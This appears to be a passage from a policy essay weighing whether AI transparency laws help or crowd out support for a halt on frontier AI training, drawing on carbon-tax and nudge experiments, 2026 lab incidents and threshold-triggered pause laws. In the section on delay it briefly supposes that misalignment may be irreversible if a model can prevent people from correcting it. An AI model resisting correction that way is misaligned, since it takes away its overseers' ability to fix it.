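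In the first experiment, 201 people imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% of them adopted it. The others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Only 55% of them adopted the tax, alone or with the nudge, even though choosing the nudge did not require giving up the tax. A repeat with 800 people found smaller drops of about eight percentage points, which were not statistically significant.

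To check whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once, the researchers gave some participants a nudge about retirement savings instead. Support for the carbon tax stayed at 44%, whereas the green energy nudge cut it from 45% to 26%. The mild policy reduced support for the strong one only when both addressed the same problem, as transparency and a halt do.

People trained in policy also showed the effect. Among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, 76% of those who considered the tax before the nudge supported the tax, compared with 59% of those who considered it afterwards. In a similar experiment with the general public, considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

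The last experiment found a simple remedy. Among people who considered the nudge first, support for the tax rose from 60% to 72% if the researchers explained that the nudge would have only a small effect on emissions. Support for the nudge itself hardly changed. Advocates of AI transparency could likewise say plainly that their law would not stop a company from building a dangerous model, and they would probably lose few supporters by doing so.

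Later research has been mixed. The experiments in *Costly Distractions* found that people who had read about individual solutions proposed fewer systemic ones and assigned governments less responsibility. But *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) found no such effect among about 1,200 people in Iran and Australia. Participants rated different mixes of individual actions and government policies, then said how strongly they supported government action. In the second experiment, some people saw only individual actions, others saw only government policies, and a third group took a science quiz. Support for government policies was about the same in all three groups.

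Ghasemi and colleagues did find that Australians who reported seeing more individual solutions in daily life supported climate policy slightly less. That is only a correlation, and most of their other measures showed no such pattern or the opposite one. They suggest that differences between countries or in experimental design may explain why their results differ from the earlier ones. The design seems important to me because their participants rated policies, while those in the carbon tax experiments decided whether to adopt them. Someone who has just adopted one policy may feel that the problem is already being dealt with.

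All of these experiments measured what people said about imaginary decisions, not what legislatures did. Researchers could easily reuse the carbon tax design with an AI audit law and a halt to frontier training, which would be more informative than arguing by analogy with climate policy.

### Why someone who wants a halt might still support transparency

Winter and Bullock think strict measures such as a treaty against frontier AI are bad policy. They argue that people who favor such measures "should still support" the milder ones while continuing to campaign for more, because the strict measures have no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

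The invented payoff table helps show when this is right. Transparency was worth 3 units against misalignment and a halt was worth 12. If the benefits add up, someone who cares solely about misalignment should oppose transparency only if passing it would lower the chance of a halt by more than 25 percentage points. If a halt has a 10% chance, the drop can't be that large, so transparency is worth having even if it rules out a halt. Someone who gives a halt a 50% chance has more reason to worry, because that chance could fall by more than 25 points. A modest loss of public support could also decide a close vote, so the drops in the carbon tax experiments don't translate directly into lower chances of passing a law.

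The milder measures could also make a later halt work better. Officials can't enforce a halt unless they know who has enough chips to train a frontier model. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would last until a regulator could review models, so hiring reviewers now would make a later pause more practical and probably shorter.

Fist and colleagues make a similar claim about "pacing" automated AI research. They would set thresholds at which the research becomes too risky, then encourage companies that cross them to move staff and computing power into safety work or wider use of existing AI. They think pacing will be impossible without preparation, and that managing it would probably take a much larger CAISI than the $84 million version they recommend as a minimum.

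This argument is weaker for the other camps. A government can require DNA screening without knowing anything about a company's safety tests. People worried about concentrated power may find a more capable government harder to restrain unless the limits on its use of AI come first.

The legislative record is ambiguous about whether transparency laws lead to stronger measures or replace them. California passed a transparency law in 2025, and a year later its officials recommended a power to order models shut down. The law may have contributed, but the summer's break-ins probably did more to change the officials' minds. In New York, the governor replaced a ban on releasing dangerous models with transparency rules, but she might otherwise have vetoed the whole bill.

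### What followed the incidents of 2026

Mengesha notes that many researchers expect strict AI rules to become politically possible only after a harmful incident or a near miss. Several occurred in the summer of 2026, and the public learned about them within weeks or months. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes the Sanders and Casar bill as a response to the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

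By early December, none of the main US responses had put a new binding duty on frontier developers. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the ban bill had passed, the White House accord was voluntary, and California had not yet changed its law.

Illinois adopted binding audits in July, but its legislators had passed them before the breach. That month, Leicht and Phillips-Robins predicted that Congress probably would not pass a major AI bill in 2026. With a few weeks left in the year, they appear to be right.

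This is only a partial test, because the incidents injured nobody, Congress had an election in November, and a few months is a short time to write a good law. A disaster that killed many people would probably produce a faster response, though not necessarily a better one.

When officials imposed export controls on Mythos in June, they had the authority to act but understood the model poorly, so better information would have helped most. After the July breach, clearer authority would have helped most, because the public eventually had a detailed account of what had gone wrong but no federal agency had a clear duty or power to require a fix.

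### When delay matters

The common package can be worth having even if it is too weak to prevent a catastrophe. In the earlier example, perfect reporting raised the chance of stopping a dangerous model from 6% to 8%. That is a real gain for a cheap measure, but it still leaves a 92% chance that the model isn't stopped. Whether a government can start with the common package and add a stronger response later depends mostly on how much warning it will get and how long the stronger response takes.

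A few weeks' warning may be enough to patch software, but not to prepare for a biological attack. If vaccines and stockpiles take three years to prepare and the warning comes one year before an attack, the government has to start two years before the warning. A reporting law can't solve that problem, however well it works. Delay is also harmful when a decision can't be undone, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights or exporting advanced chips. Misalignment may also be impossible to undo if a model can prevent people from correcting it.

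Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if transformative AI is close and serious dangers are appearing. They suggest rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met. For example, Congress could pass a law now that requires a company to pause its automated research if its models cross a defined threshold. This would save the months or years legislators would otherwise need to respond to a warning sign. People who doubt that the threshold will ever be reached would also have less reason to object, since the rule would place little burden on them if they were right.

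Such a law would depend heavily on the threshold and on who decides whether a company has crossed it. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while a trigger that isn't sensitive enough lets harm build up unnoticed. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed one of the company's own warning thresholds. A company that decides alone can postpone a pause by interpreting the evidence in its own favor, so the law would need to give the decision to someone outside the company.
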